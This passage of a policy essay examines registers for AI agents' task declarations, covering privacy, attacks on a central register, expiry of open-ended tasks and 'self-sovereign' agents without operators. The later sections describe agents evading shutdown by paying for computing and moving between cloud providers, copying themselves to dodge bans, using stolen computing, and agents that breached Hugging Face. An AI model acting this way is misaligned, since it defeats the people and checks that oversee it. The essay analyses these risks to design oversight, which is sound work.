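A task declaration can reveal more than a purchase does because it states what somebody is trying to do, such as find a divorce lawyer or compare HIV clinics. Twenty million declarations a day would amount to 7.3 billion a year, and a government that could search them would have a record of people's plans. Declarations could also expose company secrets. If a drug company's agent declared that it was looking for suppliers of a particular chemical, a competitor could guess what the company was developing.

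DRCF's paper explains that UK data protection law requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for a given purpose. A task register could follow this principle by leaving the details with the operator and storing little more than a task number, the operator's name, an expiry date and a hash of the declaration. Pseudonymous identifiers could hide Anna's name from the airline.

A hash alone would not keep the declaration secret, because someone could hash likely sentences, such as "Book a trip to Lisbon for at most €900", until one matched. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each declaration before hashing it and keeping that number private. Even then, an index that showed which clinic Anna's agent had contacted could reveal her illness, so access to the index would also need limits.

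A central store would attract attackers, and Moussa and colleagues list vulnerability to compromise as a weakness of centralised records. Attackers who could read the entries might learn which agents could make large payments that day. Changing the entries could do more direct harm. For example, if airlines accepted bookings only from agents with open tasks, an attacker could stop all those agents from booking by closing every entry. The register should therefore hold no passwords or payment details, and it should require the operator's digital signature before closing a task early.

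Keeping the details with operators makes a single breach less damaging, but investigators have to trust the operators not to lose or destroy the files. If the travel company deletes Anna's declaration, the hash proves that the declaration existed but doesn't show what it contained. The law would need to penalize operators for missing files as well as false ones, and set a date after which they must delete their records. A long retention period would help people who discover harm late, but would also leave private information exposed for longer.

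### Tasks with no natural end

Some useful tasks never finish. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's dots act without waiting for a prompt and point out changes that users may have missed in their email and calendars. Anna might ask one to "watch for changes to my travel plans", and it could never report that task as complete.

The register could make every task without an end date expire after 30 days unless it is renewed. At renewal, the agent's software would list what the agent had read and done, and which permissions it had not used. Anna could then renew the task, narrow it or let it end, and an agent she had forgotten would lose its access within a month.

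Default expiry could interrupt essential tasks and burden users with renewal requests. An agent that reorders medicine might stop while its user is in hospital, so essential tasks would need advance warnings and a second person who could renew them. If 10 million people each had one agent that needed renewal every 30 days, they would receive about 333,000 requests a day in total. DRCF's paper warns of "consent fatigue", where people approve requests automatically because there are too many to read. Yearly renewal would reduce the total to about 27,000 a day, but an abandoned agent could then keep working for up to a year.

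Long intervals would be safer if agents had to declare watching and acting as separate tasks. Anna's standing task could let the agent read her calendar and airline messages for a year, but not spend money. If the airline cancelled her flight, the agent would need a new declaration to rebook it, with its own budget and an endpoint that day. Reading her messages for a year would still be a privacy risk, but an agent she had forgotten about could not use her card.

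### Agents with no operator willing to file

Every filing rule depends on somebody following it, but the operator may be a criminal, or a company that has closed and left its agent running. Worse, there may be no person controlling the agent at all. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes "self-sovereign" agents that would pay for their own computing and could move between cloud providers, so there would be no single place to switch them off. The agents that breached Hugging Face were not self-sovereign, since they were running on OpenAI's computers. The essay argues that self-sovereign agents are inevitable and that some people intend to release them.

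The essay proposes giving self-sovereign agents permanent identifiers. Agents could trade as long as they obeyed the law, but any that committed crimes would lose access to the legitimate economy and have their assets frozen. The essay opposes a complete ban because agents with no lawful way to earn money would have more reason to steal it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for agents that need money to keep running, but permission to trade would also make it easier for a dangerous agent to pay for more computing power.

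If such an agent filed its own task declaration, it would have no responsible person to name. A deposit could partly replace one. For instance, an agent with €500 on deposit might get permission for tasks that could cause losses of up to €500. But money can't undo the release of somebody's medical records, so some tasks should remain unavailable to agents without a responsible person. The essay also suggests restricting their ability to buy property and use machinery such as bulldozers.

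Deciding which agents to ban would also be difficult. If the ban applied to a single instance, the agent could copy itself and apply under a new identity. Banning every self-sovereign agent based on the same model could exclude thousands of innocent agents for one agent's crime. The essay considers both options and says that a ban on a whole model family should probably require more than one crime.

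The best places to enforce registration may be services that an agent cannot easily do without. Running a powerful model costs money, so cloud providers could ask for a responsible person or a deposit before renting out large amounts of computing power. Banks could do the same before opening accounts. Hadfield and colleagues warn that strict limits on ordinary payments might push agents towards cryptocurrencies, where identities are harder to check and payments cannot be reversed. An agent running on stolen computing power would also avoid the cloud provider's check.

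These checks would also inconvenience people. Hadfield and colleagues note that identity systems can make people prove that they are not agents. If an airline wanted to exclude every unregistered agent, it would have to check Anna too when she booked a flight herself.
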